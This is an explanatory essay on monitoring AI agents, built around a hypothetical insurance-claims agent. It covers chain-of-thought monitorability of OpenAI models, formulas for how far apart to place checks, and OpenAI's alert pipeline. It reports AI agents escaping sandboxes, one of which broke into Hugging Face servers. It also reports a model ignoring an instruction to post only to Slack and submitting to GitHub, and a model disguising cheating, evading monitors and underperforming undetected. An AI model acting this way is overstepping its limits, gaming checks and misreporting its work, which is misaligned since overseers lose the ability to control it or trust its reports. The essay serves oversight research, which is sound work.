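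Six months later, OpenAI looked at chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction in only 1.7% of them, while Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of instruction, so a quirk of one task probably doesn't explain it.

The range of lengths matters because longer chains are harder to control. The Decoder reports 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at 10,000 characters. That is probably more than 2,000 tokens, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that comparing chains of the same length understates the change, because Astra can also do the same work in fewer words.

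Two of OpenAI's examples help to interpret the figure. In one, Astra was asked for the name of an official with a certain nickname, but told to think about anything except the question. It described a quiet room and then gave the right name. It didn't need written reasoning to recall a name, so the text hid no long computation. In the other, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, and its calculation remained readable. Astra can evidently change the form of reasoning it needs and leave out what it doesn't need, but neither example shows it disguising a long computation as something else.

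*The First Few Tokens Matter* compares controllability and monitorability across 12 models and six of the monitorability evaluations, and finds that the relationship depends on both the type of instruction and the evaluation. High controllability therefore doesn't necessarily mean low monitorability. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss weaker relationships. A rise in a model's controllability is a reason to test its monitorability again, but it can't replace that test.

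### GPT-6 Astra's decline

OpenAI also ran the monitorability suite on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it was given everything, but better when it was given only the actions.

Most of the loss in the reasoning-only tests came from short or empty chains that left out the evidence. With longer chains, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in Destructive Actions and in a health test called Patient Opinion. There, the intervention changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the intervention. The insurer could face the same problem at step 7, because policyholders often have their own opinions about what caused the damage.

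On coding tasks that tempted the models to cheat, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise code, while Sol was more likely to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but descriptions like Astra's mean that a monitor has to judge what the model is doing without relying on the model's own account.

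The size of the measured decline depends on whether the models are compared at equal length or at the same effort setting. Comparing them at equal length tests whether the same amount of text is as informative as before. The decline is much larger at the same effort setting because Astra writes less, and this is the decline a customer would experience, such as an insurer that replaced Sol with Astra at medium effort.

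Matching chains of reasoning by length can also hide part of the problem. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that Astra can shorten its reasoning disproportionately when it knows about the monitor. If misconduct itself shortens the reasoning, comparing only chains of equal length removes some of the loss that the comparison should measure.

The better results for monitors that see only actions have several causes. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the intervention, which is a real improvement. In one task from ShadeArena, a test of hidden side tasks, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. Elsewhere, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. OpenAI discounts the result in one environment because it came largely from two misses.

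In separate tests, OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage without the monitor noticing. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only the model's reasoning. But it rarely evaded a sensitive monitor that was designed for the test and saw the full trace. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority level, which pages the security team. Astra could also underperform undetected when asked to, and watching its actions gives much less protection against that.

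OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down only the harmless parts of a harmful plan. This objection is sound, because an agent that favoured some policyholders could show all its calculations and leave out only its reason for choosing them. OpenAI's test is good evidence against hidden calculations but much weaker evidence against an unstated motive.

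The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its own tests of Astra as an agent. It also warned that its estimate of how much Astra can do without written reasoning may be too high, because some of the test problems might have been in the model's training data.

### Why monitorability may be falling

Korbak attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or training pressure applied directly to the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater capability explains all of it, because the drop is larger than earlier trends suggested and is concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide. That pattern is suggestive, but ShadeArena and one of the health tests are among the environments where the gap largely closed at longer reasoning lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore explains at least part of the pattern, whatever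 made it shorter.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models may affect monitorability. It measures their effects on two proxies for monitorability, controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought.

Models did more without written reasoning when pretraining had made them better at predicting text (lower perplexity). Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

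The finding on reinforcement learning is surprising because the March study found that training with automatically checked answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect probably depends on the tasks and the model's starting point. The finding on architecture makes it harder to dismiss architecture as a cause in general, but doesn't establish how much architecture contributed to Astra's decline.

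OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its text may never use that ability to hide anything. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors in some of the study's tests. The insurer can therefore use the study to predict the direction of change, but not how many cases of misconduct its monitor will miss next year.

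Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that further training can restore monitorability in models that have lost some of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which should at least reveal a decline before customers depend on the model.

### What the tests cannot establish

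Every score depends on the verdict the testers treat as correct. In an outcome-property test, the grader can be wrong. When OpenAI read traces from Confirmation Consent, which tests whether a model gets permission before it acts, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader. Sometimes the monitor and grader disagreed about which file operation needed permission, and sometimes the permission came in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. In an intervention test, nobody can label the individual traces, so the testers must rely on the statistical correction.

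Rare misconduct is a more basic obstacle to measurement. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the public part of OpenAI's suite to a version of Google's Gemma that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public outcome-property dataset, so there was no misconduct for a monitor to detect. On the other tests, its monitorability was close to that of the ordinary Gemma model, but those tests couldn't show whether a monitor would notice misconduct.

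Even a few bad traces give only a rough estimate. Guan and colleagues require at least three. If a monitor flags all three, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate still runs from 29% to 100%. To estimate a rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs about 62 bad traces. If the insurance agent misbehaves in one claim out of 1,000, the tester would have to collect about 62,000 claims and find the bad ones without the monitor's help.

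Testers induce misconduct by adding hints, setting tasks that tempt the model to cheat, or telling it to commit sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was told to commit sabotage. These tests show what a model can do when asked, but not how often it would do so unprompted. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in real work.

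The monitor has an unrealistic advantage too, because the testers ask it about a specific property. A monitor told to look for the influence of a patient's opinion will probably detect more than a monitor told to look for anything improper in an insurance claim. The insurer's monitor could easily do worse than its published score.

As models misbehave less often in tests, evaluators will have to rely more on tests that don't involve misconduct, such as whether a monitor can identify which theorem a model used in a proof. These tests provide plenty of cases, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well they predict whether a monitor will catch real misconduct.

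## Choosing how often to check

Every check takes computation or somebody's time, so the insurer also has to decide how far apart to place its checks. That depends on what it loses by checking late. If the agent gets a sum wrong, it has to repeat the work done since the error. If the agent has started to favour some policyholders, every further step does harm that repeating the work won't undo, so this problem needs a different formula from the first.

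### Ordinary errors and rollback

Software can run a check after every *k* steps. If the check finds an error, the software discards those *k* steps, returns to the last point that passed, and lets the agent try again. Engineers call this rollback. A smaller *k* requires more checks but reduces the work lost when an error occurs.

Zhao and colleagues derive the total work required, counting one agent step as one unit. Let *n* be the number of steps in the task, *ε* the chance that the agent gets a step wrong, and *c* the work required for one check.

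1. One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*.
2. All *k* steps are right with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>.
3. The agent therefore needs (1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup> attempts per segment on average.
4. The task has *n*/*k* segments.

Multiplying these gives

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup>

The formula gives the amounts of work below for a 16-step task, assuming GPT-6 Astra's 4.9% error rate and a check that takes as much work as one step.

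| Steps between checks | Segments | Attempts per segment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.05 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.11 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.22 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.49 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.23 | 38.0 |

When *ε* is small, the cost per step is roughly 1 + *c*/*k* + *εk*. The second term is the price of checking, which falls as the interval grows, and the third is the price of repeated work, which rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at *k* = √(*c*/*ε*). The exact optimum is

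*k*\* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*), where *β* = −ln(1 − *ε*)

In the example, the square root gives 4.5 and the exact formula 4.0.

Because of the square root, the best interval changes slowly with the error rate. If a better model made errors a hundredth as often, the interval would grow from about 4 steps to about 45, not to 400. Small departures from the best interval also add little work. Checking every two steps or every eight takes only 8% to 10% more work than checking every four. A designer can therefore move a check by a step or two to reach a natural boundary, such as a finished calculation or a tool call.

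The rule resembles J. W. Young's rule for long computer calculations, where operators periodically save the state so that a crash doesn't destroy all the work. His interval is longer by a factor of √2 because a crash in his model loses half an interval of work on average, whereas an error in reasoning stays hidden until the next check and the agent has to repeat the whole segment.

### Testing the formula on GPT-6 Astra

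Zhao and colleagues finalized these predictions before testing them on chains of 16 calculations like the ones they had used to estimate Astra's error rate. A program checked each segment without error, and they counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps.

| Price of a check | Exact optimum from the formula | Best tested interval, predicted | Best tested interval, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
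| 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 11.6 | 16 | 16 |

The agreement in the last row is weak evidence, because the formula gives almost the same value for an interval of 8 (71.7) as for one of 16 (71.5). The number of attempts per segment is a better test. The predictions for intervals of 1, 4 and 16 were 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23, and Astra needed 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08.

They then compared whole policies on 100 new chains each, with a target of completing at least 90%. The candidates included no checking, a majority vote over repeated answers, a check on every step, rollback, and a combination of step checks and rollback. Rollback every four steps did best on the calibration data. Of the policies that met the target on the new chains, it also used the fewest model calls, averaging 25.2 per chain with one failure in 100. An unchecked chain uses 16 calls but fails about half the time.

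The measured number of calls matched the forecast exactly, but the forecast must have drawn on more than the theorem's formula. At 0.874 calls per check, the formula alone gives 23.8 calls, which is below the 95% interval of 24.1 to 26.4 for the measured number.

The check was also unusually convenient. Four rounds of multiplying by one constant and adding another have the same effect as one round with suitably chosen constants. The program combined the constants this way and compared the results, so it could have done the calculation itself. The price of 0.874 came from a different check, in which Astra gave a yes-or-no verdict on a single step. The experiment shows that the policy works when a reliable check is available at that price, but few insurance findings come with such a check.

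In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether dividing the work helps at all. They gave Astra 70 chains of 16 competition mathematics problems, in which each problem depended on the previous answer.

| How Astra worked | Correct final answers | Chains with every answer correct | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
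| One problem per call, with only the result it needed, and a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

Working in checked steps got every chain right but used about two and a half times as much input as a single call. The two methods' final answers differed on only five chains, and if the methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same one about 6% of the time. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of the shorter prompts. The single call's 93% success rate suggests that a strong model often doesn't need intermediate checks to get a chain of school mathematics right, though the software can't stop a single call partway.

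### When the rollback formula fails

The formula gives every check the same price, however many steps it covers. The insurer's check after step 13 fits this description, because a program recalculates the payment from the documents without reading the agent's steps. A language-model judge that reads every step does not. If its price is *v* for each step in the segment, the total becomes

*n*(1 + *v*)(1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup>

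A longer segment then doesn't reduce the total effort of checking and puts more work at risk, so the best interval is one step. With *v* = 1, the total work in the example is 33.6 when each step is checked, 39.1 when every fourth step is checked, and 71.5 when there is one check at the end.

Many judges fall between these cases. A judge may have to read the whole insurance policy at every check, which is a fixed amount of work, and then the agent's steps, which is work that grows with the number of steps. If the fixed part is *u* and the variable part is *v* per step, replacing *c* with *u*/(1 + *v*) in the original formula gives the best interval. If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, the best interval falls from 4.0 steps to 3.3.

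The formula can be useful even when errors aren't independent. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of an error at the next step always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the expected cost lies between the formula's results for those limits. For example, with limits of 2% and 10%, the expected cost of checking every four steps is between 21.7 and 30.5. The limits must also hold after every rollback. A step that the agent always gets wrong breaks this condition, and the software would repeat the segment forever unless it passed the segment to a person after a few retries.

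The formula also assumes a perfect checker. With an imperfect one, it can be worth using two kinds of check at different intervals. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example in which an agent with a 5% error rate has to complete 1,020 steps. Checking a single step takes as much work as 0.2 steps, misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of good steps. A perfect check on a whole segment takes as much work as 2 steps.

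| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1,845 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1,666 |
| One cheap check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1,435 |

The simple check removes nearly all the errors, so the perfect check rarely triggers a rollback and can cover ten times as many steps. Both policies that include a perfect check end with no errors, while running two simple checks per step leaves a small chance of one. For the insurer, this favours using simple programs to test figures and dates throughout the claim and reserving a person or strong model for a few points. The result depends on invented rates and assumes the second check is perfect, so the insurer would have to repeat the calculation with its own figures.

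### Harm that continues until someone notices

Rollback cannot undo damage that misconduct does outside the trace. Engineers have a similar problem with equipment such as a standby generator, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. In the standard model, set out in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, each inspection has a fixed cost, and the owner also loses a constant amount per unit of time from the failure until the inspection that finds it. The book also shows that if a failure is equally likely at any moment between two inspections, it goes undetected for half the interval on average.

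The following derivation illustrates how this model applies to an agent. Its figures are invented, and it is not an established result about language models. Let *λ* be the chance that misconduct starts at a given step, *h* the harm it does at each step while it continues, *d* the chance that a check detects it, and *c* the compute a check uses. Both *h* and *c* are measured in model calls.

1. Checks cost *c*/*k* per step.
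2. Misconduct that starts between two checks continues for *k*/2 steps, on average, before the next check.
3. A check that detects misconduct with probability *d* needs 1/*d* attempts on average. The misconduct therefore continues through another 1/*d* − 1 intervals.
4. In total it lasts *k*(1/*d* − 1/2) steps and costs *λhk*(1/*d* − 1/2) per step of the agent's work.

The total cost per step is

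*c*/*k* + *λhk*(1/*d* − 1/2)

which is lowest at

*k* = √(*c*/(*λh*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

Suppose misconduct starts once in 10,000 steps and does harm equivalent to 50 model calls at each step, so *λh* is 0.005. If a check takes one call, the formula gives the following intervals.

| Chance that a check detects the misconduct | Best interval in steps | Average duration of misconduct in steps | Total cost per 100 steps |
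|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 16.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

A less sensitive monitor should run more often, but more frequent checks only partly make up for its lower sensitivity. A monitor with a 10% detection rate should run more than four times as often as a perfect one, and even then misconduct lasts more than four times as long.

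The insurer has to decide which problems can persist from step to step. Its claims take only 16 steps, and if the agent starts each one afresh, a mistaken motive in one claim may end with that claim. A false rule in a notes file that the agent consults for every claim would keep doing harm until somebody removed it. For a problem like that, the insurer should count steps across claims. Checking every 20 steps, the best interval in the first row, then means slightly less than one check per claim.

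Some harm becomes apparent without a check. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies systems that show symptoms some time after they fail, so either the symptoms or an inspection may expose the failure. Policyholders will often complain if they receive too little but probably won't if they receive too much, so the insurer needs its own checks more for overpayments than for underpayments.

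The values of *λ* and *h* are the weakest part of the calculation. The insurer can estimate an ordinary error rate from a few hundred steps, but if misconduct starts once in 10,000 steps, the insurer may have no examples of it. The square root in the formula reduces the effect of a bad estimate. If the true value of *λh* is four times the estimate, the interval is twice as long as it should be and the cost is 25% above the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a schedule for an unknown failure probability that limits the worst-case cost.

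### False alarms and blind spots

Somebody has to investigate each false alarm. If a check on honest work raises a false alarm with probability *f* and each investigation takes effort *a*, the average effort per check rises from *c* to about *c* + *fa*. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and investigations equivalent to 60 model calls, this average rises from 1 model call to 4. The best interval then doubles, from 20 steps to 40 for a perfect monitor and from 11.5 to 23 for one that detects half of the misconduct.

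The insurer can use this to choose between monitors with the same published score. Both monitors in this table score 0.76 on OpenAI's g-mean².

| Monitor | Best interval in steps | Total cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of bad traces and 5% of good ones | 32.7 | 24.5 |
| Flags 95% of bad traces and 20% of good ones | 68.6 | 37.9 |

The less sensitive monitor is cheaper here because the more sensitive one would make investigators spend more time on honest claims. If investigating an alarm cost nothing, the more sensitive monitor would be cheaper.

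*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that take time and can be wrong. The simpler formula here depends on the further assumption that each check has an independent chance of detecting the misconduct, which is doubtful when the same monitor repeatedly reads similar text.

The best interval between checks depends partly on why the monitor misses cases. Suppose tests show a detection rate of 50%. If each check has an even chance of detecting any misconduct, only about one case in 1,000 gets past ten checks, and the best interval is 11.5 steps. If the monitor instead misses the same half of the cases every time, checks can reduce only the detectable half of the harm, and the best interval is 28 steps.

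More frequent checks don't help with the half of misconduct that the monitor cannot detect. In a run of 1,000 steps, that misconduct would do harm equivalent to about 125 model calls per 100 steps, compared with about 7 for the checks and the harm they can limit. The patients' sex in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases was an influence of this kind, because it almost never appeared as a reason in the model's reasoning. To find out whether its monitor consistently misses some misconduct, the insurer can run it several times on traces with known misconduct. If the monitor misses the same traces every time, the money is better spent on a second check that uses different evidence, such as rerunning some claims with a neutral letter.

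### Irreversible actions

Neither formula covers an action that does all its harm at once. With a check every 20 steps and a perfect monitor, misconduct continues for ten steps on average before it is caught, which may be acceptable if each step does only a little damage. A payment to the wrong account is complete after one step, so checking twice as often would only reveal the loss sooner.

Such an action needs a check immediately before it, whatever the interval. If *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *H* the loss and *d* the detection rate, the check prevents an expected loss of *pdH*. It is worth running when this exceeds its effective price, *c* + *fa*. In the insurance claim, suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the check detects 80% of wrong payments, and the loss is the full €7,700. The check then prevents an average loss of €6.16 per claim. If it costs €0.05 to run and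 sends 5% of good payments to a person at €20 each, its effective price is €1.05. At that price, it would break even if about one payment in 5,900 were wrong.

Rollback can't reverse a sent payment, so a segment has to end before any irreversible action, even if the cost formula gives a longer segment.

### Spending a fixed budget on fewer or more checks

Both formulas space checks evenly because they use the same risk for every step. If the risk varies, the interval should too. In the misconduct formula, a stretch of work with four times the risk needs checks twice as often. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* reports that the best intervals get shorter over time for a class of failures whose risk grows with age. An agent that becomes less reliable as its trace gets longer would also need more checks late in the task. The errors in the SAFE experiments were concentrated in the first three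 steps, which would instead call for more checks early on.

The best spacing between checks also depends on the other possible uses of the computing budget. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a search for solutions to mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, a process reward model scores several partial solutions. The software keeps the best ones, extends each by *g* − 1 steps, and generates *B* alternatives for the next step, which the reward model scores before the process repeats. Setting *g* = 1 gives beam search, which scores every step, and setting *g* to the length of a solution gives best-of-*N* sampling, which scores only complete solutions.

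If scoring one alternative costs *r* times as much as generating a step, their cost model gives a cost per step, for each solution kept, of

(*g* − 1 + *B* + *rB*)/*g*

With four alternatives and *r* = 0.2, raising *g* from 1 to 3 reduces this from 4.8 to about 2.3. Only about a fifth of the reduction comes from running fewer checks. The rest comes from generating fewer alternatives, so these experiments test how often to branch as much as how often to check.

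In the experiments, the best spacing depended on the model that wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three, did best on MATH-500 with a check every three steps, reaching about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% when checked at every step. Chen and colleagues also claim that the peak accuracies at these two spacings differ by about four points, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with a check every two steps, and checking every four steps hurt its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, needed a check at every step.

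This order matches the rollback formula, in which a model that makes fewer errors can go longer between checks. But on the harder AIME competition problems, all three models tended to do better with less frequent checks once they had enough computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard problems benefit from wider exploration, or that the checker's scores are less reliable on them. If the second explanation is right, extra checks are also a poor use of computation outside mathematics wherever the checker is weak.

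With a large budget, running a 7-billion-parameter checker every two steps worked better than running a 1.5-billion-parameter one at every step. With a small budget, the larger checker gave low accuracy. Over two steps, the score changed by less than 1% of its range more than half the time, which suggests that many of the checks were redundant. In this study, a step was the text between two blank lines, so an interval of three steps may depend more on how Qwen divides its text into paragraphs than on the reasoning itself.

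In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that larger budgets favour finer checks. Their results don't support this, because at both budgets checking whole solutions worked better on easy problems and checking steps worked better on hard ones. They also define difficulty as the chance that a solution is correct, which reverses the meaning of some of their claims. Chen and colleagues' findings deserve more weight, although their models date from 2024.

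### Sending checks where the doubt is

A system can also decide at each step how many checks to buy. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, treats calls to an expensive checker as the scarce resource. The model proposes several possible next steps in a structured form, and the software handles them in this order:

1. A program rejects proposals that break explicit rules, such as one that uses an undefined symbol. This needs no call to the checker.
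2. A small trained network ranks the remaining proposals by how promising they look.
3. The software decides how many of them to send to the checker. It sends more when their scores are widely spread.
4. The checker judges those proposals, and the model continues from the best one that passes.

Qu tested this on MATH with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and added the components one at a time.

| Method | Checker calls per problem | Accuracy |
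|---|---|---|
| Check every proposal | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Reject rule-breaking proposals first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the proposals and check a fixed number | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number with the spread of scores | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The complete method did better than beam search, which used 64 calls and reached 51.8%, and it used 30% fewer calls. The paper's abstract gives a saving of 44%, which these results don't support. The reason for the last improvement is unclear. Qu treats a wide spread of scores as a sign of doubt, but it could equally mean that one proposal is clearly ahead. He also argues that extra checks are most useful when many proposals are close together, which seems to imply the opposite rule.

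The general approach still suits the insurer. Adding €6,200 and €2,000 at step 12 needs at most a check by a program, while step 9 may deserve several checks if the damage looks like gradual deterioration. If the insurer assigns checks according to how much doubt the agent expresses, it may miss errors, because an agent can apply the wrong exclusion without expressing any doubt. Some checks should therefore go to findings picked at random, as in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm.

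### Models that recheck their own work

Reasoning models already run many checks of their own. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in mathematical traces from four open-weight models. Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the trace. They were most common on MATH-500, whose problems are easier than AIME's, so models don't seem to save reflection for hard problems. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks found nothing wrong.

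The rechecks could still be worthwhile despite that last figure, depending on how much the rare correction saves. If an agent gets 4.9% of its steps wrong, a perfect check on each step finds nothing 95% of the time. Even at the best interval of four steps, it finds nothing 82% of the time. The share of useful rechecks also varies with the sample. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues assembled from older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary.

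The better evidence comes from stopping the rechecks. When a small classifier detected that a model was about to recheck a result, the software inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. In the selective version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary.

| Model | Change in accuracy, all rechecks stopped | Change in length | Change in accuracy, selected rechecks stopped | Change in length |
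|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

Stopping every recheck lowered average accuracy for all three models, so some rechecks were useful. Stopping only selected ones left accuracy roughly unchanged and still gave most of the saving. Individual results ranged from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 2.9, and the AIME sets have only 30 problems each. The averages suggest that these models recheck more than they need to, but they don't show that fewer rechecks improve accuracy.

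These rechecks can't replace the insurer's own checks. In the SAFE experiments, models that checked their own steps did slightly worse than models with no checks. The insurer also shouldn't count a model's "let me verify this" as a completed checkpoint. If the insurer wants to save tokens by suppressing rechecks, it should start with findings that a program will recalculate anyway.

### What neither formula prices

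The rollback formula counts computation, and the misconduct formula adds the harm that checks might limit. Neither accounts for legibility, so the schedule that minimizes either total may leave a trace that is harder to follow. If the insurer checked only after step 13, a single verdict would cover the cause, the exclusions and the amount. A reader would know that the payment was right but not whether anyone had considered the exclusions. Rollback can also remove failed attempts from the trace, which makes an insurance claim that the agent got wrong three times look straightforward. Solving the whole task in one call or suppressing rechecks may leave out signs of hesitation that would have helped a reader decide where to look.

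The insurer can treat the calculated interval as an upper limit and add checkpoints wherever a person will need a separate finding. A policyholder whose claim fails needs to know whether the insurer disputed the cause or applied an exclusion, because each calls for different evidence in reply. This is a good reason to check steps 7 and 9 separately, even though they are only two steps apart and the rollback formula, with the values used above, would cover both with one check.

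## Running checks on working agents and responding to alarms

A check prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on its result. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes how the company checks its own agents through a series of automated reviews that ends with a human responder. OpenAI greatly expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, in which agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox (an isolated environment without internet access) and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests when the incident began.

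### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an agent taking an offline evaluation finds a way to contact an outside server. This case is invented, but NDTV Profit and Diario TI report the stages the alert would go through.

1. Activation probes scan the model's internal states and flag this stretch of work. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the evaluation.
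3. If this reviewer finds the contact suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history, run code in an isolated environment and look up the purpose of the evaluation, which matters because the testers may have permitted the contact.
4. For sensitive work such as evaluations, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. It then determines whether to alert a person.
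5. Members of the security and training teams receive a page, usually within 15 minutes of the first alert. They examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically in the meantime.

OpenAI uses separate investigating agents for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that require someone to intervene, and can page people directly when the work doesn't go through the comparison with logs. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger.

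The comparison with logs is especially valuable because the evidence doesn't come from the agent's text. If the agent writes that its connection to the server failed, the network log can show that data went out.

For a single alert, the stages that OpenAI calls layers work as successive filters rather than as backups for one another. An incident reaches a person only if every stage passes it on. Suppose the stages make mistakes independently, and the probes pass on 95% of real incidents, the reviewer 90%, the investigating agent 90% and the comparison with logs 95%. A person then hears of only 73% of incidents. In return, there are few false alarms. If the same four stages pass on 10%, 5%, 10% and 10% of innocent work, only one innocent stretch of work in 20,000 leads to a page.

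These rates are invented because, as Diario TI points out, OpenAI's post gives no detection figures. The company reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, but acknowledges that part of the advantage comes from a prompt it had optimised for Sol.

### The random sample and the 30-minute limit

OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. A single bad act that the probes miss still has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. An agent would have to commit 14 such acts before the chance that at least one was reviewed passed one half.

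Like the random reviews in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, the sample is more useful for measuring what the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 8,000 of 100,000 stretches of work. The reviewer gets those plus a random 4,600 of the other 92,000. If it finds misconduct in three of the 4,600, the probes probably missed about 60 cases, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. The estimate leaves out any misconduct that the reviewer also can't recognise.

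OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, and all internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, straight to the reviewer without using the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means that OpenAI doesn't want to depend on them where a miss could be most serious.

For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Neither event comes at a fixed time, and an agent can work for hours within one turn. OpenAI is moving towards running the reviewer at least every 30 minutes. Even then, up to 45 minutes could pass before a person hears of misconduct, including the usual time for a page but not the time the reviewer needs. The delay would be longer if the first check missed the misconduct.

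An agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service. But the contest rules asked for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and submitted its method to GitHub. A check every 30 minutes might have caught the search. A check after the submission would have been too late, because several contestants saw the method before OpenAI withdrew the entry, which it did quickly, and they later used it.

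### How quickly the alarms came

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the Hugging Face agents with its current monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services.

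These are the company's own figures, and nobody has published an independent validation of them. They also come from a replay, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to a monitor or a pause, as live agents could. OpenAI strengthened the system after studying this incident, so it may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

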